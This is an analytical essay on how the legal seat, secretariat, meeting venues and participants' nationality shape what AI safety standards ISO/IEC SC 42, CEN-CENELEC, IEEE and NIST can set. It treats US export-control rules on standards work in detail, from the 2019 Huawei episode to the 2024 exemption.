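# How the host jurisdiction of AI standards organizations shapes what safety rules they can set

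## The four standards bodies and the ways a host country can affect them

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or gives guidance for a product, a test or a way of running an organization. Four bodies write many of the standards for artificial intelligence. One is a joint committee of two Swiss associations, ISO and IEC. The others are the pair of European associations CEN and CENELEC in Brussels, the engineers' association IEEE in New York, and NIST, a US government agency that convenes companies and researchers in a consortium.

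Each of these bodies is governed by the law of its host jurisdiction, the country or legal order where it is registered, is managed or meets. That law can affect who attends meetings, what participants may tell each other and whether the finished text has any legal weight. The host may therefore matter a good deal for safety rules on advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them). It may matter less if the participating companies and the voting rules determine the outcome wherever the body is based.

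### What a standard is and how a draft becomes one

The Croatian standards institute, HZN, defines a standard in the usual way, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantive point, but it doesn't require unanimity. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) adds that compliance with a standard is "not compulsory".

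The members of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as ANSI for the United States and DIN for Germany. Each committee has one member as its secretariat, which handles the committee's documents, meetings and ballots.

A draft goes through roughly the same steps at each body. Someone proposes a project, and the committee decides whether to take it up. A working group of experts writes a text, the committee circulates it for comment, and the experts answer the comments and revise. The members then vote, and the body publishes the text if enough of them approve. ISO's final ballot requires two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, according to the encyclopedia entry *ISO standard*. The ISO/IEC Directives, in a copy hosted by Metanorma, exclude abstentions from the count and prohibit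 formal discussion of a document at meetings while it is out for ballot. Bargaining over a disputed clause therefore has to happen earlier, in the working group and the comment rounds.

Developing a standard can take years. For ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organization, the committee set up an advisory group in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. It approved a justification study in April 2020 and a project plan that October, according to its history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The standard was published in December 2023, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The last steps can go faster. DIN (2026) published the draft of a European AI standard, EN 18286, in February 2026 and took comments until 20 April. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July, as Digital Policy Alert reports.

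### Why AI laws lean on standards

Legislators tend to write technical duties in general terms. The EU's AI Act requires risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity from providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or critical infrastructure, but leaves most of the engineering detail to others. The European Commission requests harmonised standards, which are European standards that support an EU law, and describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. It has requested them for the AI Act in ten areas, including dataset quality and the logging of a system's operations. These standards give companies specific requirements to build to, and parliament does not have to vote on test methods.

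The European Union's timetable for applying the AI Act depends partly on two private associations, CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to draft standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. In July 2026 the European Union (2026) amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, whose recitals cite the "delayed preparation of standards". The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

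The preamble to the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also encourages the development of international standards, on the ground that they make production more efficient and trade easier.

### The four bodies

**ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. Its parent organizations are Swiss, but according to ISO, ANSI runs the secretariat from Washington and an American, Wael Diab, chairs the subcommittee until the end of 2027. The members are national standards bodies. In November 2024, the leaders of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Its best-known document is ISO/IEC 42001.

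**CEN-CENELEC** is the usual name for two Brussels associations of European national standards bodies that work together. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to join through their national body. European Commission officials attend the meetings to check that drafts fit the AI Act, but they do not write the drafts. The best-known document is EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act.

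**IEEE**, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that publishes standards through its Standards Association. Individual engineers and companies take part directly rather than through national delegations. Its best-known AI document is probably IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns in system design. ISO lists IEEE as a liaison to SC 42, meaning an outside organization that follows the committee's work but has no vote.

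**NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, belongs to the US Department of Commerce. Its best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance. The agency also runs a consortium of more than 280 organizations. The first membership list, which NIST (2024) published in February 2024, included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple alongside a trade-union institute and Apollo Research, a small organization that tests models. In May 2026 NIST changed the name from AI Safety Institute Consortium to NIST AI Consortium. The consortium does not publish standards of its own in the ISO sense. One of its groups writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST hands on to private standards bodies, where other people vote on them. (Recent NIST pages use "super intelligence" where they used to say AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal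 agencies to switch terms, and as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out, the legal definitions have not changed for now.)

### Degrees of binding effect

No standards body can bind anyone by itself. SC 42 has no inspectors, and CEN cannot fine a company that ignores its standards. A standard is binding, as the term is used here, to the degree that ignoring it has legal or practical consequences, and those consequences come from outside the body.

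At the lowest level, the standard is voluntary. A company follows it because it is useful or makes the company look good, and a competitor that ignores it faces no consequences. NIST's framework starts at this level.

Contracts and certification can also make it costly for a company to fall short of a standard. A hospital or a bank can write the standard into its purchase terms, and a supplier that doesn't meet it then loses the sale or faces a claim for breach of contract. Customers can also insist that an auditor certify the company's compliance. At its plenary in autumn 2022, a year before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, SC 42 had already agreed to launch a ballot on requirements for the firms that would audit and certify AI management systems.

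The presumption of conformity is an EU legal mechanism. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirement it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that it does. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and it was purely voluntary until 14 October, when the Official Journal published a Commission decision citing it. From that day, meeting the unchanged text gave a presumption of conformity with one article of the AI Act, on quality management.

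A legal duty is the strongest degree, because a law or regulator requires compliance with the standard and allows no alternative. In an example from outside AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) notes that revised standards for the biometric data in electronic passports will be mandatory from 2030. The committee wrote them at the request of the International Civil Aviation Organization, but the international rules for passports make them compulsory.

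### How a host country can matter

**The law of the seat.** A host can rewrite the rules under which a standards body works. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports Commission proposals to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies a larger role in it. A host can also apply pressure indirectly. In November 2026 the EU Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission, which requests the AI standards, for more transparency in how they are drafted (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

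Where the government runs the body, it can set the agenda outright. In its invitation to new members, NIST warns that the consortium's activities are "subject to change based upon current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". The renaming in May 2026 came with a shift towards measurement, innovation and the promotion of American AI, which the government could make without a ballot of the members. A slide deck from NIST (2026) gives the agency's AI centre similar aims, including shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The programme still includes some safety work, as NIST restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security at the same time as the renaming.

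A host country can control who takes part by refusing visas, forbidding dealings with named organizations or vetting applicants. NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply to its consortium but screens every applicant before offering an agreement, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. The host has less control in SC 42, because each national standards body picks its own experts. China's standards body led a working group in 2024, when SC 42 had an American chair and secretariat.

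A host country's laws can limit what participants in a standards body may share or agree on. Export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and technical information to foreign persons, and might cover the details of a test for dangerous capabilities. Competition law restricts agreements among rival companies, which make up much of a standards committee.

Legislators and regulators can give a standard legal force without hosting the body that wrote it. California, for example, could make an ISO standard compulsory in the state, which Switzerland, where ISO is based, cannot do. Hosting gives a jurisdiction an advantage here only when the same legal order also decides the legal effect of the body's standards. This applies much more to the EU and CEN-CENELEC than to Switzerland and ISO.

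### The rival view

There is a good case that the seat matters little. Companies pay for most of the experts' time, and they can take a project elsewhere if they dislike how one body handles it. The JTC 1 plan counts hundreds of consortia as competitors and says that many new information technology standards start there, partly because people think consortia are easier and faster to work in, and partly because most consortia give their documents away. If companies choose the forum, the host's law may be little more than one factor in their choice. The voting rules also suggest that the seat matters little. ANSI runs the secretariats of both JTC 1 and SC 42, yet in JTC 1 the United States has one vote among 47 participating members.

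The two views are hard to separate because hosts and interests overlap. Many of the companies with the most at stake in advanced AI are American, and NIST is a US government agency. If the host country matters most, the same requirement should fare differently under different hosts, even when the same companies attend. If interests and votes matter most, the requirement should fare about the same wherever those companies go, and its chances should change when the voting rules change. Both predictions need checking at each step, from the law that applies to a body to the legal force of what it publishes.

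### An example requirement

One requirement, in two parts, can serve for comparing all four bodies:

- (a) An outside evaluator must test a model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before release.
- (b) A developer must not release a model above a stated threshold of those capabilities.

Part (a) prescribes a procedure. An auditor can check whether a test took place, who ran it and whether it came before the release, without judging how dangerous the model is. Standards bodies are used to this kind of work. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover how an organization runs its processes, and NIST's task group on chemical and biological security exists to exchange approaches to evaluation. The weakness of part (a) is that a company could commission the test, see an alarming result and still release the model in full compliance.

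Part (b) would keep a finished product off the market, so the companies with the most capable models have the most to lose from it, and governments that want those companies to succeed may well side with them. The committee would also have to agree on a threshold, and to choose one sensibly, its members would need to compare test results that some of them may not be free to show to foreigners. Competition authorities also watch for agreements among competitors about when none of them will sell. Finally, part (b) depends on part (a), because applying a threshold requires a measurement.

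As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for general-purpose models and was relying on a voluntary code of practice. Until it does, CEN and CENELEC could publish either part as an ordinary standard, but neither part, however well drafted, could carry a presumption of conformity.

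## Finding out which country's law applies to a standards body

More than one country's law usually applies to a standards body. It has a registered seat in one country, while its staff, meetings and participants may be in several others. Four questions identify the countries that matter:

1. **Where is the body incorporated?** The law of that place governs the body as a legal person, including the rights of its members and the courts where they can sue.
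2. **Who runs the committee?** The organization that handles documents and ballots must obey the law of its own country, which may differ from the law of the seat.
3. **Where does the committee meet?** The government of that country decides which delegates may enter.
4. **Whose nationals and companies do the work?** People and firms remain subject to some of their home country's laws, such as export controls and sanctions, whichever committee they join.

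Anyone planning to propose the example requirement should answer all four questions before choosing a standards body. The answers can differ within a single committee, as they do for SC 42.

### Where the body is incorporated

ISO's 2026 statutes define it as a non-governmental, not-for-profit association under articles 60 and following of the Swiss Civil Code. Swiss choirs and sports clubs use the same articles. ISO's seat is in Geneva unless the organization decides otherwise. Swiss law governs anything the statutes don't cover, and only the Geneva courts can hear legal disputes among members or officers. IEC has the same legal form and seat, according to its 2025 financial statements (IEC (2026)), although it began in London in 1906 and moved to Geneva in 1948. JTC 1 and SC 42 are committees of these two associations and have no separate legal personality.

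Swiss association law is mostly about procedure and doesn't cover how dangerous a model may be. If a resolution breaks the law or the association's own rules, a member that did not agree to it has a month from learning of it to ask a court to annul it. A national standards body could try this if ISO had ignored its own voting rules, though it would probably start with ISO's internal appeals, which go from the technical committee to the Technical Management Board and then to the Council. Neither route would help much if the body only thought the threshold in part (b) was too high.

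ISO and IEC, both based in Geneva, have much less special protection from Swiss law than a treaty organization has. *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland in Geneva, lists both as "quasi-governmental" organizations with a tax agreement, ISO's dating from 2006 and IEC's from 2008. Only three others are in this group, including the airlines' association IATA. The International Telecommunication Union, a treaty body that also writes technical standards, has a full headquarters agreement.

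Under Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007), a private association can qualify as quasi-governmental if most of its members are states, public-law organizations or entities with governmental functions, its structure is like that of an intergovernmental organization, and it operates in at least two countries. The *Host State Ordinance* allows such associations inviolable archives, exemption from direct and indirect taxes, and freedom to hold and transfer funds, but not immunity from lawsuits or a right of entry for delegates. ISO and IEC are therefore ordinary Swiss associations for most purposes, though they have tax advantages.

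**CEN and CENELEC** are international non-profit associations under Belgian law and share a management centre in Brussels. Belgian law governs them roughly as Swiss law governs ISO, but EU law also applies to them. The EU's standardisation regulation, Regulation 1025/2012, recognizes both associations by name, lets the Commission request standards from them and requires them to encourage small companies, consumer groups and others to take part. A 2022 amendment reserved the main decisions on Commission-requested standards for the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries. EU legislators thus changed who decides inside two private associations without changing Belgian association law. Switzerland has no comparable law for ISO and IEC.

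IEEE is a not-for-profit corporation organized in New York State. After the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, IEEE (2019) published a set of questions and answers saying that the department's actions apply to the IEEE work of participants who are not US citizens and live abroad, because IEEE is subject to US laws. An engineer in Munich who joins an IEEE working group therefore has to consider US law, even if she doesn't work for an American company.

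**NIST** is a US federal agency, not an incorporated body, and Congress sets its tasks and budget. Its parent, the Commerce Department, also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations. Members join NIST's consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract with the agency. The consortium is not an association with a general assembly, so members can't vote to overrule the agency or replace its leadership. ISO's members, by contrast, elect their president and can amend the statutes by a three-quarters vote.

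### Who runs the committee

The Swiss seat explains little about SC 42's daily work. ANSI, a private American non-profit, runs the secretariats of SC 42 and its parent, JTC 1, with its own staff. ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* lists six more JTC 1 subcommittees with American secretariats, including those for cloud computing and biometrics.

If only one participating member applies to run a subcommittee's secretariat, the parent committee appoints that member. In other cases, ISO's Technical Management Board decides. When the United States holds a secretariat, ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) makes ANSI "ultimately responsible to ISO" for the secretariat's proper performance. The procedures must also be implemented "consistent with applicable U.S. laws", so ANSI has to satisfy both ISO's rules and American law. Usually that causes no trouble,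 but if US law forbade ANSI's staff to deal with a particular member, ANSI could not disregard the prohibition on the ground that ISO is Swiss.

American interests also pay for the work. Before ANSI itself takes on a secretariat, the interested parties must commit to covering its costs for at least three years, and ANSI's ISO Council looks for documented evidence of strong US interest. ANSI says its mission is "to promote U.S.-based technology globally". A company or government outside the United States might reasonably question how neutral such a secretariat is.

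The rules limit what a partisan secretariat could do. The ISO/IEC Directives require it to stay neutral and to separate the proposals it makes as a secretariat from those it makes as a national body, and members can appeal. ANSI may have some influence over the timing of a proposal and how smoothly it moves, but it cannot add part (b) to a draft or remove it against the other members' wishes.

ISO gives its own employees stronger protection. Members may not seek to influence the staff of the Central Secretariat in Geneva, and the Secretary-General may not take instructions from any member or outside party except where the statutes specifically provide for it. These rules don't cover the people who run SC 42 from day to day, because they work for ANSI, an ISO member.

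The other three bodies are simpler. Danish Standards holds the secretariat of JTC 21, the European AI committee, whose parent associations have their seat in Belgium. EU law applies to both the secretariat and the associations, along with Danish law for the former and Belgian law for the latter. At IEEE, volunteers chair the working groups with support from Standards Association staff, who are based mainly in New Jersey. At NIST, federal employees run the consortium and follow the instructions of whichever administration is in office.

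### Where the committee meets

Where a meeting is held matters because delegates may need visas. Consular officers decide whether to grant them, often on grounds unrelated to standards, and neither ISO nor the national body hosting the meeting can issue one. A refusal or a delay of a few weeks can keep out the only expert who understands a proposal.

The best-known case concerns WAPI, a Chinese security protocol for wireless networks. In 2004 China proposed it to SC 6, the JTC 1 subcommittee for telecommunications, where it competed with IEEE's 802.11i protocol. When SC 6 met in Orlando, Florida, that November, the Chinese side complained that some of its experts had not obtained US visas in time, which left it short of specialists to explain and defend WAPI.

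The complaint alone doesn't establish that American officials meant to keep the experts away, since slow visa processing would have had the same result. The missed meeting also can't fully explain why WAPI lost. National bodies chose between the two texts more than a year later, in ballots that ended in March 2006, and they voted by correspondence, which required no visa. But the Chinese experts did lose a chance to answer objections in person in Orlando, which can matter a good deal while opinions are still forming.

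The chair, the committee manager and the host country's national body must all agree on the date and place of an ISO committee meeting. The manager of a subcommittee also consults the parent committee's secretariat. In SC 42, the chair is American, and ANSI supplies both the manager and the parent committee's secretariat. Only ANSI can invite an ISO committee to meet in the United States, and the American sponsors pay for those meetings. ANSI is well placed to influence the calendar, but a meeting abroad depends on another country's offer to host it.

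SC 42's plans suggest that ANSI has not used this position to keep meetings in the United States. In December 2020 ISO listed six future venues for the subcommittee: Paris, Moscow (planned for October 2021), Salerno, Sydney, Tel Aviv and Vienna. All six were provisional, so the list shows only where the committee was willing to plan meetings. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, with ANSI as secretariat, scheduled its November 2025 plenary for Chengdu, which left Chinese authorities to decide on American delegates' visas.

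A change of venue can shift the problem to other delegates. Moving a meeting from Florida to Chengdu may help Chinese experts but make travel harder for employees of American AI companies or the US government. Tel Aviv would have excluded Iranian citizens, whose government forbids them to travel to Israel. There are few experts on dangerous-capability testing, so a substitute for one who can't attend may be hard to find. Anyone who expects a dispute over the example requirement should therefore find out early where the decisive working-group meetings will be held.

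Online meetings reduce the difficulty. Many ISO/IEC JTC 1 working groups now meet virtually, and the committee wants more virtual meetings so that more members can take part. A working group could draft most of part (a) without anyone travelling. The other legal duties still apply, though. For example, an engineer who shows a slide to colleagues abroad in an online meeting may be exporting technical information.

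CEN and CENELEC meetings in most EU countries fall under the common Schengen visa rules, while one hosted by the British member would fall under UK rules. IEEE working groups choose their own venues, and many meet online. NIST's main campus is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, so foreign participants must satisfy US entry requirements to attend meetings there.

### Whose nationals and companies do the work

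More than 4,500 experts take part in JTC 1 through national bodies, each of which decides its position under its own rules and its country's law. The American position on an SC 42 draft comes from a technical advisory group that ANSI accredits, China's from the Chinese standards body, and Germany's from DIN.

A national delegation may still include people from foreign companies. Under ANSI's rules, a "U.S. National Interested Party" can be an American organization, a government entity, a citizen or permanent resident, or a foreign company's US branch, if the branch is authorized to do business in at least one state. A Chinese or French developer with such a branch could help shape the American position. Multinational companies can often influence other countries' positions too, through subsidiaries there, if the local standards bodies accept them. Finding out who supports or opposes the example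 requirement means checking the experts' employers as well as the countries they represent.

Which laws apply also depends on a participant's employer. Suppose an engineer from an American AI company brings results from a test of biological capabilities to a working-group meeting in Seoul, to help SC 42 set the threshold in part (b). South Korean law determines whether she may enter the country. Swiss association law and ISO's rules determine whether the group's decisions are valid, and ANSI, which circulates documents to the subcommittee, has to follow American law. US export controls may restrict what she can show the other delegates, even though the meeting is in Korea and the parent associations are in Geneva. A British evaluator with results from the same test would need to check British law, and possibly American law if the technical information came from the United States.

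Part (a) causes fewer of these problems. A group can specify that an outside evaluator must test a model before release, and define who counts as an outsider, without exchanging hazardous details. Participants' nationality becomes a legal issue mainly when the group wants to prescribe the tests themselves.

Some national members of CEN and CENELEC are from outside the EU, such as those of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. American companies can take part in JTC 21 through European subsidiaries if a national body accepts their experts. IEEE and the NIST consortium are both based in the United States, and participants join them directly instead of through a national body.

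### The four bodies compared

| Body | Where is it incorporated? | Who runs the committee? | Where does it meet? | Who does the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** | Nowhere in its own right; ISO and IEC are associations under Swiss law, with seats in Geneva | ANSI, from Washington | In countries whose national bodies offer to host, or online | Experts chosen by national bodies, each under its own country's law |
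| **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** | Nowhere in its own right; CEN and CENELEC are Belgian non-profit associations, also subject to Regulation 1025/2012 | Danish Standards | Mostly in Europe, or online | Experts chosen by European national bodies, including some from outside the EU |
| **IEEE** | New York State, as a not-for-profit corporation | Volunteer chairs with staff of the Standards Association | Wherever the working group chooses, or online | Individuals and companies from many countries, who join directly |
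| **NIST consortium** | Not incorporated; part of the US Commerce Department | Federal employees | In the United States, or online | Organizations that sign an agreement with NIST, including some foreign ones |

The usual mistake is to look only at the address on a standards body's documents. American companies that take part in SC 42 are still bound by American law, even though ISO is based in Geneva. A newcomer who sees the Geneva address may wrongly conclude that SC 42 is neutral ground where American and Chinese developers can compare test results freely. The address is a much better guide for NIST, because three of the four answers are American and the fourth depends on whom a US agency admits.

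The US government can restrict what American participants in SC 42 share, and its consulates can refuse a visa for a meeting in Florida, but it has no legal power to tell the German or Japanese standards body how to vote on part (b). People who learn that ANSI runs SC 42 may overcorrect by treating it as an American committee, which could be just as misleading for the example requirement.

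## Checking export controls before sharing technical material

Sharing technical material in a standards meeting can count as an export. Before circulating a paper on the example requirement, its author should check whether the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover the contents and whether anyone in the group works for a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organizations.

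### How a conversation can be an export

The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. IEEE (2019) warned its members that even an email or a conversation could transfer such information to a restricted company, and that violations could lead to large fines or prison.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to everything in the United States and to everything of US origin wherever it is, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (text current in August 2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A test method written in California is still subject to the EAR when a Korean colleague forwards it to Beijing. A method written in London can be too, if controlled American technology makes up more than a quarter of its value. The limit is a tenth if the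 method is going to an embargoed country such as Cuba or Iran, and for a few kinds of technology any amount counts.

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary items are classed as EAR99, which covers items that are subject to the regulations but do not appear on the Commerce Control List of sensitive items. Others are on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest form of control. Americans can send either kind to most foreign recipients without a licence.

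The Entity List removes that freedom for particular recipients. It names foreign companies, institutes and people that the US government believes are acting, or are likely to act, against American security or foreign policy. For Huawei, the licence requirement covered even EAR99 technology. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) explains that a committee of government departments adds names by majority vote but can only remove them by unanimous vote. A company can therefore be added halfway through a standards project and may stay on the list for years.

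The EAR do not cover some information, including published information and the results of fundamental research. Standards bodies relied heavily on the exclusion for published information in 2019.

### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. IEEE issued its first statement on 22 May, and the next day its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, set ground rules for meetings. Listed companies could attend public sessions, submit and present proposals, and vote. Other participants could vote on those proposals and discuss them with the listed companies in public sessions. Listed companies could not take part in technical discussions in leadership meetings, and the association left participants to consult their own lawyers about private conversations.

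These rules allowed Huawei to remain in IEEE's standards work. The protests arose because IEEE had barred Huawei employees from peer reviewing papers submitted to its journals. The China Computer Federation responded by cutting ties with an IEEE division (Tang, *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation*, 2019). Ten Chinese professional societies jointly wrote to urge IEEE to correct its mistake (South China Morning Post, *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*, 2019).

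IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June (3 June in Chinese reports), after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publication activities. IEEE said the restriction was meant to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk.

According to the questions and answers that IEEE reissued on 2 June, Huawei employees could join any open meeting. A meeting counted as open if any fee was reasonably related to its cost, all interested and technically qualified people were meant to be able to attend, and those present could take notes. Huawei employees could also sit on leadership committees and vote on budgets, nominations and elections, even in closed meetings, but they had to stay out of closed technical discussions. IEEE could still accept sponsorship from Huawei and pay its employees' travel costs.

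The answers also depended on whether a group's members were people or companies. In a group with individual members, IEEE treated an engineer from an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company like anyone else. In a group with company members, it applied the parent's restrictions to her, because IEEE's rules allowed the parent to take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. Someone bringing the example requirement to IEEE should therefore check which kind of group will handle it, as well as who employs the participants.

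IEEE's incorporation in New York mattered because it makes IEEE the exporter if it sends a controlled manuscript to a reviewer at a listed company. An association in Geneva would have had less reason to restrict its reviewers. But IEEE's ban on such reviewers went further than the US government thought the law required, and IEEE dropped it within weeks. When it imposed the ban, IEEE faced heavy penalties for violations, unclear rules, and little time to get advice.

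Moving the work to another host country would not have freed American participants from US export controls. When the Commerce Department temporarily allowed some standards work with Huawei in May 2019, it named ISO in Geneva and ETSI, a European telecoms standards body based in France, alongside IEEE. Americans would not have needed permission for work in ISO and ETSI if Huawei's export-control listing applied only to bodies in the United States.

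### The Commerce Department's rules from 2019 to 2024

A temporary general licence took effect on 20 May 2019, initially for 90 days. It let companies deal with Huawei as necessary to develop standards for 5G mobile networks in a recognized international body. It did not cover work on AI standards or standards on any other subject.

In August 2019 BIS listed 46 more Huawei affiliates, extended the temporary licence and removed its 5G permission. ANSI (2019) reported the bureau's reasoning that existing provisions of the EAR would "suffice". On 19 August BIS also published its interpretation of the rules, the *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019). Under this interpretation, where a listed company was involved, participants needed a licence to disclose controlled technology in a non-public working group, by email within the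 standards body or through a closed document repository. The same applied to position papers and drafts that disclosed such technology with no intention of making it public.

The opinion suited bodies with open meetings better than those with closed ones. IEEE could point to its public sessions. In an ISO committee, national bodies choose the experts and most working drafts are not public, so an American member would have found it harder to rely on the exclusion for published information. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that standards groups routinely exchange preparatory material that nobody means to publish. Some of that material might fall under the ban, and Wiley reported that the uncertainty had in some cases discouraged Americans from taking part.

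BIS withdrew the opinion in June 2020 and replaced it with an exemption. BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let participants release EAR99 and anti-terrorism-only technology to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates without a licence, provided they did so in a "standards organization" and to help develop or revise a standard. The rule did not cover software or any other company on the Entity List. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked that all listed companies be treated equally (SIA, 2020).

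Most of the 22 comments that BIS received complained that participants in standards meetings often don't know who employs the others, because many bodies don't require members to state an affiliation. An exemption for Huawei alone was of little use to an American engineer who couldn't rule out that someone from another listed company was in the room.

BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption in September to the rest of the Entity List, and added software and some encryption technology. It also replaced the definition of a standards organization with one of a "standards-related activity", so the exemption depended on the activity rather than the type of organization. The exemption required an intent to publish the resulting standard. BIS asked for comments on whether the exemption was broad enough for the United States to keep its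 lead in several fields, including AI.

The 2022 exemption lifted only the licence requirement that came from the Entity List. Other restrictions, such as those on military users, still applied. Since June 2020 BIS had also added more than 400 entities to the list with licence requirements based on other provisions. A careful company therefore had to keep screening the members of every group it joined.

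Six of the nine relevant comments on this rule argued that export controls were still holding back American participation. One organization expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another commenter thought standards bodies would have to separate exempt work from their other activities and monitor what members said to each other. BIS largely agreed, writing in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to view the United States as a "less than ideal place" for meetings.

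This is some of the best evidence that a host's law can drive work away, but it is imprecise. The commenters wanted looser rules, so they had reason to stress the damage, and BIS gave no figures for companies that withdrew or meetings that moved. Still, BIS was describing harm caused by its own rules, which agencies don't often do without good reason.

The July 2024 rule moved the exemption to a different part of the regulations. Earlier versions waived a licence requirement, but the items remained subject to the EAR, including its record-keeping duties. Now technology and software that pass the test are not subject to the EAR when someone releases them for standards work. An American participant sharing such material no longer needs to know which listed companies are in the group, but Treasury sanctions require a separate check.

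Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the Wi-Fi Alliance and UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards developer, welcomed the change. The Technology Trade Regulation Alliance also supported the approach but thought it covered too few types of items. This objection matters more for dangerous-capability tests than for Wi-Fi.

### The July 2024 test, in order

The release must first be for a standards-related activity. The definition is broad and includes developing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, as well as conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or organization meets it. The material must then pass two checks:

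1. **What type of item is it?** It must be EAR99, on the Commerce Control List for anti-terrorism reasons only, or one of a few specified kinds of encryption software or technology.
2. **Is the standard published, or will it be?** The work must either concern a standard that is already published or take place with the intent to publish the resulting standard.

Material that fails the first check is not exempt even if it passes the second, so a committee cannot exempt more sensitive technology by promising to publish its standard.

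The second check is whether the participants intend to publish the standard. If they do, a working paper they release for work on it can qualify even if the paper itself stays in the committee's files. This rule suits closed committees such as ISO's much better than the 2019 opinion did.

BIS confirmed that a standard can count as published even if it requires a fee or membership, as long as any interested member of the public could pay or join. One commenter worried about copyright, because the EAR define published information as available without restrictions on passing it on, while many standards bodies forbid copying. BIS answered that the new exemption made it unnecessary to change that definition.

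The 2024 rule also deleted the phrase "with which compliance is not mandatory" from the 2022 definition of a standard. That phrase is part of the usual definition in trade law, where a compulsory document is a technical regulation. It created a problem for export controls because people who draft a standard often hope that a government will make it compulsory, or can't tell whether one will. Commenters gave the example of international aircraft standards, which become mandatory when countries write them into national rules.

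The deletion matters for the example requirement because its supporters may well want a legislature to require outside testing by reference to a standard. Under the 2022 wording, a cautious lawyer could have argued that a group drafting such a standard was writing a mandatory rule, so the exemption did not apply. The lawyer could also have argued that the exemption would end if the group revised the standard after the law took effect. Under the current wording, the test does not depend on whether the drafters want the standard to become mandatory or whether a law later makes it so.

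### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The exemption for standards work was still in the regulations on 17 August 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, amended several parts of the EAR, including part 734, where the exemption appears. The official summary covers advanced chips, overseas data centres and the repeal of an earlier AI rule, and does not mention standards. Anyone planning to rely on the exemption should read the current wording of section 734.10 first.

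The repealed rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had created a specific control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that let anyone with enough computing power run it. The control covered the most advanced closed models. It exempted models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The November 2026 amendments formally repealed the rule.

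A committee can write either part of the example requirement without seeing any weights, but an outside evaluator carrying out part (a) might need them if questioning the model through an ordinary interface is not enough. The repeal removes one possible reason for a licence. Unpublished American weights are probably still subject to the EAR, though, so a developer should assume that it needs a licence before sending them to a listed company. If weights now count as EAR99, the July 2024 exemption might conceivably cover sending them to an evaluator who is checking a model against a published standard. But BIS described the exemption as one for "low-level" technology, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this reading without asking the bureau first.

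### The example requirement in three cases

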